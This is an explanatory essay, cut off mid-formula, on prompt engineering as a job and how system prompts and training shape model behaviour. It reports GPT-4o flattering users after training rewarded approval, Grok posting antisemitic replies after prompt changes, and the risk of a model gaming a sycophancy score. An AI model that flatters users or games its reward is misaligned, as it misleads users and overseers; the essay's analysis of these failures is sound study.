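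Indeed searches for prompt engineering jobs rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell to between 20 and 30, according to People Matters, citing the Wall Street Journal. Even the later level is at least ten times that of January 2023. These figures measure the curiosity of job seekers, who had just read about salaries of $335,000, rather than the number of posts that existed.

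The other much-quoted evidence is a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, which asked what new roles their companies were considering. Prompt engineer came second from bottom, according to Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*. Jared Spataro, who runs marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, told the Wall Street Journal that the prediction of prompt engineering as a hot job was "not turning out to be true at all" (Davis, 2025, *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI*).

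Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) gives a less dramatic picture. A research firm surveyed 31,000 people in February and March 2025, but Microsoft presents the answers about new roles as those of leaders and managers. Prompt engineer is not among the ten most popular roles, which range from AI trainer (32%) to chief AI officer (27%). Those ten are within five percentage points of each other, so a low rank does not necessarily mean that few companies were interested. The question was also about roles that companies might add, so the answers do not show how many prompt engineers they already had. And Microsoft was selling AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps), which the report encourages companies to adopt.

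### Seventy-two advertisements

A much better source is *Prompt Engineer* (2025), a count of job advertisements by An Vu and Jonas Oppenlaender of the University of Oulu in Finland. On 7 April 2025, they collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries with strong technology sectors, searching for five exact titles: prompt engineer, data analyst, data scientist, data engineer and machine learning engineer. They reasoned that if prompt engineering had become part of an established job, its skills should resemble those of one of the other four.

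The search returned 34,010 records, many of them copies, because international companies post the same job in several places. The researchers used software to compare the words in each pair of postings with the same title, giving more weight to rarer words, and score their similarity from 0 to 1. They treated any pair scoring above 0.95 as duplicates, and where A matched B and B matched C, they kept only one of the three. This affects comparisons with SiliconANGLE's 2023 count, in which one job posted in a hundred cities would have counted a hundred times instead of once.

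After this step, 72 prompt engineer postings remained. Vu and Oppenlaender give the total for all five titles as 20,662, but their figures for the separate titles add up to 22,608. The larger total fits their statement that removing duplicates cut the data by about 33%. The main result, that prompt engineers account for about 0.3% of the postings, holds with either total.

To find out what employers wanted, the two academics did some prompt engineering themselves. They gave each posting to a language model and instructed it to act as an expert skill extractor, follow set steps and return its results in a fixed format. Software then grouped similar skills into eight "soft" and twelve "hard" clusters, and the researchers looked at the five most frequent terms in each cluster to name it.

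The table shows the three largest hard-skill clusters and the four largest soft-skill clusters for prompt engineers. Each percentage is a share of all the skills of that type that the model extracted, so the hard and soft figures aren't comparable.

| Cluster, as named by the researchers | Prompt engineers | Other four jobs | Frequent terms in the prompt engineer postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning & AI (hard) | 22.8% | 7.4% | large language models (22), natural language processing (16) |
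| Agile & Testing (hard) | 18.7% | 3.6% | prompt engineering (47), prompt design (6) |
| Big Data Processing (hard) | 17.8% | 25.1% | PyTorch (10), TypeScript (4) |
| Teamwork & Collaboration (soft) | 21.9% | 19.7% | collaboration (27), teamwork (10) |
| Communication Skills (soft) | 21.9% | 19.6% | communication (15), communication skills (10) |
| Adaptability & Critical Thinking (soft) | 20.3% | 20.7% | creativity (7), adaptability (6) |
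| Problem-Solving Abilities (soft) | 15.8% | 12.5% | problem-solving (14), problem-solving skills (13) |

Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering requires a distinct set of skills, but that the job title is too rare for it to count as a profession. They regard it as a skill useful in many professions.

The evidence that prompt engineering jobs are rare is stronger than the evidence that they require a distinct set of skills. On soft skills, prompt engineers differ from everyone else by no more than about three percentage points. On hard skills, they differ by about 15 points in two categories, "Machine Learning & AI", where the most frequent term is "large language models", and "Agile & Testing", where the most frequent term by far is "prompt engineering". These differences are unsurprising, since advertisements for prompt engineers would be expected to ask for prompt engineering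 and a knowledge of language models. The researchers cite an emphasis on testing when they conclude that prompt engineers are responsible for designing, testing and deploying whole systems. But A/B testing, which compares two versions on real users, comes up only three times, and their description may fit only a few of the 72 jobs.

The significance tests don't show whether prompt engineers differ from each of the other groups, because they compare all five jobs at once. With more than 20,000 postings, the differences between data engineers and data analysts would alone produce a significant result, even if prompt engineers exactly resembled one of the other groups.

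A table that they hardly discuss supports their conclusion better. The phrase "prompt engineering" occurs 47 times among the skills for prompt engineers and 285 times among those for the other four jobs, so employers on LinkedIn that day asked for the skill about six times as often under the other titles. But 285 mentions in some 22,500 postings is little more than 1%. Either employers seldom asked for the skill, or they asked for it under titles outside the study.

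Vu and Oppenlaender sensibly left the title "AI engineer" out of their study because earlier research on 367 Dutch advertisements had found employers using it for three different jobs, which would have made it an unstable standard of comparison. But people who build products on language models often have this title, and the researchers say that it has arguably come to overlap with prompt engineering. Their data can therefore show that prompt engineering had not been absorbed into data analysis, but not whether it had been absorbed into AI engineering.

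Exact matching also misses anyone whose employer used a different title, such as "conversation designer" or "LLM specialist", and a single day's data can't show a trend. The researchers expect their count to be close to the peak because people still wrote most prompts by hand in April 2025, and agents that write and refine their own prompts came into wide use only late that year. This is plausible for the need for prompts, but public interest had peaked two years earlier, and nobody ran the same search in 2023 for comparison.

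By 2026 the job was still hard to find under its own name. In a US News careers article by Kara Coleman Fields, Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, says the pure title is rare but that he meets many people who do the work as "AI agent engineer", data scientist or data analyst. An April 2026 report from the National Association of Colleges and Employers found that nearly a third of the employers surveyed wanted early-career staff who could use AI in their work, a much broader requirement than skill with prompts.

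Pay figures for the title are close to useless. For American prompt engineers, Fields reports a range of $104,000 to $168,000 from Glassdoor and an average of $62,977 from ZipRecruiter. That average is about 40% below the bottom of the Glassdoor range, so the two sites are probably not describing the same job.

### Context engineering and "LLM psychology"

While the press was declaring the job title obsolete, people who build software on language models were renaming the activity. In June 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote that he preferred "context engineering", which he defined as providing all the context a model needs for a task to be "plausibly solvable". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and former head of AI at Tesla, agreed. The programmer Willison (2025) collected both posts and explained why he thought the old name had failed.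 He had hoped "prompt engineering" would convey how hard it is to write reliable prompts, but most people took it for "a laughably pretentious term for typing things into a chatbot".

The change also had a practical reason. Karpathy describes the work as filling the context window "with just the right information for the next step". That includes instructions and worked examples, but also retrieved documents, descriptions of the tools the model can use, and a shortened history of what has happened so far. With too little of this, the model can't do the task. The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering* also quotes his warning that too much or irrelevant context may raise costs and lower performance.

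An invented example shows why wording became a smaller part of the job. Our furniture shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can search orders, check the warehouse and book deliveries. Its system prompt is 500 tokens long. Each search returns about 3,000 tokens, and a complicated complaint takes 40 searches. By the end, the context window holds 120,500 tokens, and the instructions make up 0.4% of the total. They may still have far more influence than their length suggests. But if the agent books a delivery to the customer's old address, the likely cause is an outdated record from the third search. The remedy is to remove such records before the model reads them.

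Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, describes such failures from her experience building a multi-agent system. Material from one step stays in the window and misleads the model many steps later, when nobody is there to notice, whereas a person typing into a chatbot chooses what goes into each message. She proposes judging a context by its relevance, sufficiency, isolation (keeping one agent's material out of another's window), economy and provenance. She treats prompt engineering as the first of four levels of skill and does not think it is dead. Above context engineering she puts "intent engineering", which means telling agents what a company is trying to achieve, and "specification engineering", which means putting its policies into a form they can read.

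*The Snowmobile Symptom* (von Csefalvay, 2025) agreed with what Karpathy was advocating but called the new term, "context engineering", "more confession than innovation". Von Csefalvay had always considered prompt engineering a stopgap, and pointed out that there were not millions of highly paid prompt engineers. The new name does describe different work, however. Choosing which records an agent reads is mostly a matter of databases and software, and a history graduate with a good ear for English would need considerable training to do it.

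In his post, Karpathy also compared the work to psychology. He called context engineering a science because it requires getting all those components right, and an art because of "the guiding intuition around LLM psychology of people spirits". "People spirits" is his phrase for language models, which he thinks of as simulations of people.

Goodside had already made the comparison in early 2023, when the Washington Post quoted him as saying that prompt engineers work like "a kind of [AI] psychologist". He elaborated to Albergotti that July, saying that the prompt engineer develops "folk theories of what the model is doing in its head", while understanding that there is no head.

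People use folk theories to get along with other people. These theories can be very good, but people don't usually test them, and in his 2025 post Karpathy put the psychology on the side of art, praising a kind of tact. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a linguist at the University of Washington, was unimpressed by the same activity in 2023. "It's not a science," he told The Washington Post. "It's 'let's poke the bear in different ways and see how it roars back.'" Their views are closer than they seem, because both men describe people who learn from experience how a model tends to react, and neither claims that those people run controlled experiments.

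### Responsibility for Claude's behaviour

Anthropic kept the old title and raised the pay. Two later advertisements are undated but mention Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic launched in February 2025. *Cross-functional Prompt Engineer* offers $320,000 to $405,000 to somebody who will "own and shape Claude's behaviors across all of our products". *Prompt Engineer, Claude Code* is for a similar job on one product, with the same maximum salary.

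| | Prompt Engineer & Librarian | Cross-functional Prompt Engineer | Prompt Engineer, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest salary | $335,000, later $375,000 | $405,000 | $405,000 |
| Works mainly for | Customers | All of Anthropic's products and its researchers | One product |
| Writes | A library of prompts, tutorials | System prompts, behavioural evaluations, guides to each model, prompts that generate training data | System prompts, evaluations, guides to each model |
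| Programming | Firm grasp of Python | Python, at a basic level for exceptional prompters | Experience in Python and TypeScript |
| Other background | Three to five years of relevant experience | Philosophy, ethics or psychology welcome | Heavy use of coding agents |

The librarian's job was to help customers get what they wanted from Claude. People in the newer jobs help decide how Claude should behave, and they are accountable when something goes wrong. They write the system prompts for each new model, review changes that other teams make, and lead the response to incidents, such as a model starting to flatter its users.

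Both also write a guide to each model's "quirks" and how best to prompt it. Anthropic wants a new guide for every release, so it evidently expects the old one to go out of date. In the Claude Code post, the prompt engineer has "days — not weeks" to make the product feel right after a new model arrives. Prompting knowledge goes out of date quickly, which badly damaged the market for tips and courses but is a reason to keep a prompt engineer on staff. Phelps had already said in 2023 that the way to prompt changes nearly every time you switch models.

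For the cross-functional post, Anthropic asks for a strong intuition about which problems are "promptable" and which require changes to the model itself. If Claude's answers are too long, an instruction to be brief may well be enough. But if Claude praises every business plan, an instruction to be critical might only make it criticize every plan, good or bad, and then the remedy is probably more training.

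A behavioural evaluation, which gives the model a fixed set of test inputs and counts failures using a scoring rule, can help with this judgement. The prompt engineer runs the test with several instructions. If one of them cuts the failures without causing new ones elsewhere, the problem is promptable. If none does, the problem may still be promptable, because an untried wording might work. Somebody eventually has to decide that further attempts aren't worth the time, which may be why Anthropic asks for intuition as well as the ability to write evaluations from scratch.

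This judgement resembles Calvin's work more than anything in the 2023 advertisement does. She had to decide whether a robot's behaviour came from its orders or from the way its makers had built it. Anthropic also says strong candidates may have a background in "philosophy, ethics, or psychology" that "informs thinking about model behaviors and values". This background is optional and is listed alongside experience with training methods and data science. The Claude Code advertisement doesn't mention it, and both jobs require Python.

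The cross-functional prompt engineer also indirectly affects model weights. One of the duties is to write "meta-prompts" for Anthropic's research, which instruct a model to produce synthetic data, or machine-written text, for training and alignment work. A poorly chosen sentence in a system prompt can be deleted the same afternoon, but one in a meta-prompt may shape thousands of training examples and, through them, a model that was never given that prompt.

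### Similar work under other names

OpenAI also recruits people to shape its models' character, but expects them to do so mainly through post-training. It offers $380,000 to $500,000 for a role called *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, which involves studying what makes an agent "thoughtful, clear, perceptive" and easy to work with, and turning the findings into tests, training data and rewards. OpenAI wants people who can translate subjective-seeming questions into "falsifiable hypotheses and rigorous evaluations". It accepts behavioural science as a technical foundation, alongside machine learning, software engineering and statistics.

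That job description is more scientific than any of Anthropic's, and its duties don't include writing prompts. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* post on the Personality and Model Behavior team pays $295,000 to $555,000 and calls for experience with reinforcement learning and with reward models, which score a model's replies during training. An OpenAI post with almost the same title on the Model Experience team has the same salary range and covers ChatGPT's default character. OpenAI also has a role for designers, the *Model Designer*, who works on how models "interact and resonate with users".

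If these advertisements are typical, the two companies divide similar work differently, and the occupation doesn't yet have clear boundaries. At Anthropic, a prompt engineer is responsible for Claude's behaviour and decides when a fault needs retraining, while at OpenAI, machine learning researchers study a model's personality and retrain it themselves.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has used prompt engineers for a third purpose, elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. If testers ask a model clumsily for help with a cyberattack and it fails, they may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. In July 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, the institute advertised for a "Senior Prompt Engineer" to do this work at £65,000 to £135,000. It wanted experience with chain-of-thought prompting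 and with ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Vu and Oppenlaender cite the advertisement as an example of the new role.

The AI Security Institute still needs this skill, but it also recruits for it under broader titles. An undated advertisement for a *Research Scientist* lists prompt engineering and fine-tuning, a form of further training, as ways to make sure that an assessment doesn't miss a model's capabilities. A post on model transparency with a deadline in June 2026 also had a general title, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

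## System prompts in products: the Grok and GPT-4o failures of 2025

Anthropic advertises for prompt engineers who can judge which faults a new prompt will fix. Two failures in 2025 are good tests of that judgement. In April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI tried to correct the flattery with a new system prompt, and the next day it began withdrawing the version. In July, a few lines of text led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to post antisemitic remarks within hours.

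### Changing a system prompt

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant has started flattering customers. One wants to put a three-metre sofa in a room 3.1 metres wide, and the assistant calls it a bold choice instead of warning that it will barely fit.

The prompt engineer first has to describe the wanted behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same reply would usually agree on whether it passes. For example, "Mention any problem with size, access or material before praising anything" is much better than "Be honest", which is too vague.

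The instruction comes next, preferably with its reason, as in "Tell customers about problems before they order, because returning a sofa costs them £90." The reason may help the model with cases that the rule's author didn't foresee, such as a wardrobe that fits the bedroom but won't go up the stairs. It also helps employees who later wonder whether to delete the line. Anthropic often gives reasons in the prompts it writes for Claude. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) prints old and new formatting instructions side by side. The new ones tell Claude to leave formatting out of friendly or emotional chats, because it "lends a more formal and professional tone". Breunig doesn't test whether giving a reason makes Claude follow a rule better.

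Then the shop runs a behavioural evaluation. It collects 200 realistic conversations for each version of the prompt, and somebody marks every reply that praises a plan without mentioning an obvious problem. With the old prompt 60 replies are flattering (30%), and with the new one 36 are (18%). The improvement is 12 percentage points, with this uncertainty:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 0.042

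95% interval = 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or about 4 to 20 points

So the instruction very probably helps, but the shop can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

The shop could learn more from the same amount of work by giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose 30 conversations drew flattery from both prompts, 30 from only the old prompt and 6 from only the new one. The totals are still 60 and 36, but the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points, because the calculation no longer counts the variation between easy and difficult customers as noise.

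The prompt engineer also has to check for side effects. In the same test, curt replies rose from 4 (2%) to 12 (6%). Treating the two sets as separate samples again, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. But the formula is unreliable with counts this small, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence for harm is therefore weaker than the evidence for benefit, partly because the test is too small. If the true rates were 2% and 6%, the shop would need nearly 400 conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

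Taken at face value, the figures show that the new prompt removes 24 flattering replies for every 8 curt ones it adds. If a curt reply does more than three times the damage of a flattering one, the shop should keep the old prompt or, better, try a third prompt. Statistics can't determine how bad a curt reply is. A prompt engineer who had counted only flattery would have missed the added curt replies and reported a clear success.

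### The same trade-off in current models

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, ran a much larger version of this test. They wrote 500 scenarios in which a user wants agreement or sympathy, had one language model play the user for five messages, and had another score the whole conversation. The scoring separated sycophancy (agreeing or praising without good grounds) from failures to acknowledge the user's feelings and circumstances accurately, such as replies that are correct but cold.

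They tried a baseline system prompt, a factual one that put accuracy first, and one they had designed to balance accuracy with warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

| Model and system prompt | Sycophancy | Failure to acknowledge the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, baseline | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, factual | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
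| Gemini 3.8 Flash, baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, factual | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The factual prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested. It also raised the other failure rate in all eight, though in three of them the increase could be chance. The balanced prompt looks like the best choice, though they tuned it by hand against the rules they used for scoring and warn that it may not work as well elsewhere.

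In their transcripts, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply, often because the user had pushed back. A test made of single questions would have missed most of them, which suggests that some of the shop's invented customers should push back and insist that the sofa will fit.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it uncertain about correct answers, as well as cold. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports the effect of adding an anti-sycophancy instruction to questions that contained a user's mistaken belief. The instruction often reduced wrong agreement, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao moved from a correct answer to an uncertain one at rates of 21.8% and 20.9% when the instruction was added.

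### Release, watch, roll back

Even a careful evaluation will miss rare failures. If the shop sees no offensive replies in 200 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 10,000 conversations a month, 1.5% would mean 150 offended customers. So a careful developer releases the new prompt to a small share of users first, watches what happens, and keeps the old prompt ready. It helps to decide in advance how many complaints will trigger a return to the old one, since people who have spent weeks on a change are reluctant to abandon it.

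An overall average can be misleading here too. In a study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quotes, Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released a bad change to the system prompt of its coding agent, even though it had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much, so the company added length limits to the prompt. One was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", and another limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

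Users were already complaining about the quality of Claude Code, and the complaints turned out to have several causes. While investigating, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. The score on one evaluation had dropped by 3%. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April, after four days.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model's score fell from 70% to 67%, a developer using two separate sets of tasks would need about 3,750 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The style instruction may well have caused the actual drop by limiting how much step-by-step reasoning the model wrote out. Anthropic notes that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems.

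Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. Changes that might make the model less capable now also go through a waiting period and a gradual release.

### Grok's system prompt

Grok answers publicly when someone tags it in a post on X, the social network that xAI owns. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited Grok's prompt without authorisation, and Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI described the edit only as directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

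No evaluation would have prevented this, because whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed a rogue employee for an earlier unapproved edit that briefly made Grok suppress sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. IT-Online reported that the company would also publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change.

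The July failure was worse. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepared Grok's input, and the update added old instructions that the company had stopped using. Grok soon began writing antisemitic posts and calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

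xAI then ran ablations to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect that in its response. The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and added that Grok shouldn't repeat information from the post.

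None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and under a post about a football match they would probably have produced harmless banter. Under an extremist post, the instruction to reflect the post's tone called for a similarly extreme reply. The line about giving offence removed a reason to hold back, and the demand for an engaging reply discouraged a dull refusal. Even the ban on repetition may have made things worse by encouraging Grok to add something new to a hateful thread instead of summarising it. xAI similarly concluded that the lines made Grok ignore its core values in some circumstances in order to be engaging, and reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in the thread.

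Interactions like this are hard to find by testing. Three lines can be included or left out in eight combinations, and ten lines in 1,024, and each combination may behave differently on different posts. A developer who tested each line separately on ordinary posts could easily have found no problem with any of the three. xAI didn't publish figures for its ablations, so outsiders can't tell whether one line was mostly responsible.

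If xAI's account is right, Grok roughly followed its instructions. Musk himself complained that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are only predicting the next word. That may be true, but it is an odd explanation for this failure.

xAI removed the cause by deleting the old instructions, without retraining the model. But a few days later, it found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the internet when people asked for its surname and picked up a viral meme from the episode, in which Grok called itself MechaHitler. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching in such cases. Willison noticed that xAI later added "even when asked" to the end of the instruction.

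### GPT-4o's training

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised people's ideas and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The problem began in post-training, and OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of how it happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

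A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up a fraction w of the total:

frank reply = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

At w = 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At w = 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Once w passes one third, training makes flattery more likely in every similar conversation. A developer can cause this unintentionally by giving slightly too much weight to a signal that is usually informative.

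OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Its evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. But that test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training, so it was a poor check on a model that had learned to earn approval. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

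The fault was obvious by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night because it could do so quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

GPT-4o's fault seems to have been partly in its system prompt, as Grok's was, and not only in its weights. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote at the time that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". The old message, part of which Willison (2025) published, told the model to "adapt to the user’s tone and preference". That is very close to one of the lines xAI blamed ten weeks later. OpenAI didn't list the system message among the causes in its longer account.

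OpenAI could have separated the effects of training and the system message by running a sycophancy evaluation on the old and new weights, each with the old and new messages. If flattery rose with the new weights under both messages, training was the cause. If it rose only with the new weights and the old message, OpenAI might have kept the update and changed the message. Training is the likelier main cause, but OpenAI's account contains no such comparison, so nobody outside the company can say how much the wording contributed.

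### Choosing between a new prompt and retraining

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) concludes from the episode that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On its fixed test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying ones.

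These are large improvements, though a model trained against a sycophancy score may partly learn to get better scores rather than to be less sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues discourage training models against their own judge for this reason. The system card also doesn't measure whether GPT-5 became colder as it became less flattering.

The factual prompt in *FIGS* removed nearly nine tenths of GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy, so "limited" is too strong as a general description of prompts. A better argument for retraining is that a system prompt works only where somebody includes it. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the model doesn't get those instructions and would have to write its own.

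Retraining isn't guaranteed to fix the problem either. Pulipaka and colleagues cite research in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic. How well character training carries over to new situations is a separate question.

A prompt is the right tool when the model lacks a fact. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks because of US export controls. Claude's training data ended before this, so a model asked about the suspension might well have denied it. Anthropic put a short notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt, telling Claude that it knows about the events "only from this notice" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Retraining a model to add one piece of news would make little sense, as would retraining it to add one business's rule, such as the furniture shop's refund policy.

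It is harder to tell whether a habit comes from training or from the system prompt, because a habit created by training may show up mostly under one prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

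OpenAI's comparison of training outputs suggested a cause beyond the Nerdy prompt. The reward for the Nerdy style scored replies with goblins or gremlins higher than replies without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. As the creatures became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did.

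By then OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before these fixes. So OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex's prompt. Like the Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's prompt, this was a reasonable stopgap. The instruction made the habit less visible in one product but didn't remove its cause from the model's weights.

### Published prompts

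Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a public archive of the core instructions for Claude's consumer apps, lets outsiders follow some of these repairs. In early 2026, the prompt for Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The prompt for Opus 4.7 in April no longer had that line. Willison (2026) suggests in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that this was probably because the new model no longer overused those words.

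By September the ban was back in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, this time with the explanation that Claude is honest by default and such words "come off as disingenuous". *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's answer to a common complaint about Claude's style. Given this reason, a model might also avoid "to be perfectly frank", which isn't on the list.

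Other changes are unexplained. The same prompt has a long new section that forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics, and Willison suspects it is connected to the lawsuit music publishers had filed against Anthropic days earlier.

Published prompts are useful evidence only if they match what the model receives. When xAI blamed the line about political correctness in July 2025, Willison looked for it in the history of Grok's published prompts and couldn't find it. He called xAI's manual process for publishing changes "clearly not adequate for the job". Anthropic's archive also leaves out some text, including the descriptions of Claude's tools.

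Copying a published line into another product is also risky, because it may correct a habit that product's model doesn't have. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default than its predecessor, and that OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that say "be concise". A furniture shop that moved an old prompt with that instruction to the new model without testing it could get curter replies.

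## Experiments on politeness, threats, tips and expert roles

Many well-known prompting rules never went through an evaluation like the furniture shop's. Users told each other to say please, offer a tip, threaten the model or tell it that it is an expert because doing so had once seemed to work.

The tipping rule began with a joke about tipping ChatGPT, which a programmer known as Thebes posted in late 2023. Somebody asked whether a tip would help, so she tested it. She told the model that she wouldn't tip, that she would tip $20 for a perfect solution, or that she would tip up to $200. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, she concluded that offering a tip worked.

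Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told a panel in Miami in 2025 that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", and suggested threatening them with physical violence (Laptop Mag, *We don't circulate this much*).

There was evidence for kindness too. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* cites a Google DeepMind experiment in which "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" helped a model with grade-school mathematics, perhaps because patient online tutors write like that. But Kojima and colleagues had already found that a phrase almost identical to the second half of that prompt worked without the first half.

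### A hundred attempts at each question

In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested politeness on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the subject score 65%. One prompt opened with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". They also ran the test's usual prompt, which specifies the format of the answer, and a version without that instruction. They asked each question 100 times with each prompt.

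Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question 100 times and applied three standards for passing it, which required at least 51 correct answers, at least 90, or all 100. With the usual prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47% of the questions at the 51 standard, 36% at 90 and 30% at 100. The right standard depends on the use. Answering a question correctly 60 times in 100 is enough for a company that runs the model many times and takes the most common answer, but if customers each ask once, about four in ten will get a wrong answer.

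The researchers compare these results with the 25% expected from guessing, and conclude that neither model clearly beat guessing at the strictest standard. That conclusion is too harsh, because someone who guessed afresh on every attempt would get almost no question right even 51 times in 100.

The answers varied even though the researchers had set the temperature to 0. Commercial systems don't always give exactly the same answer at that setting, so one test per question isn't enough.

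Politeness made no consistent difference. With GPT-4o, "please" and the order tied at the strictest standard, and the order scored 4 points higher at the majority standard, which could be chance. With GPT-4o mini, "please" scored 6.6 points higher at the majority standard, the only clear difference among the six comparisons of the two phrases.

Removing the formatting instruction had a larger effect. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1. At the majority standard, each model's score changed by only 1.5 points, one up and the other down. So a stated format made the models more consistent without helping them get more questions mostly right.

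### Large effects that cancel out

On single questions, the choice between "please" and "I order you" sometimes made a large difference. GPT-4o got question 158 right 61 percentage points more often with "please", and question 105 right 63 points more often with "I order you". These differences are far too large to be chance, although with 198 questions, chance alone would produce about two differences that pass a test at the 1% level.

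If d is the change in accuracy on one question when "I order you" becomes "please", the change in the average is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₉₈) / 198

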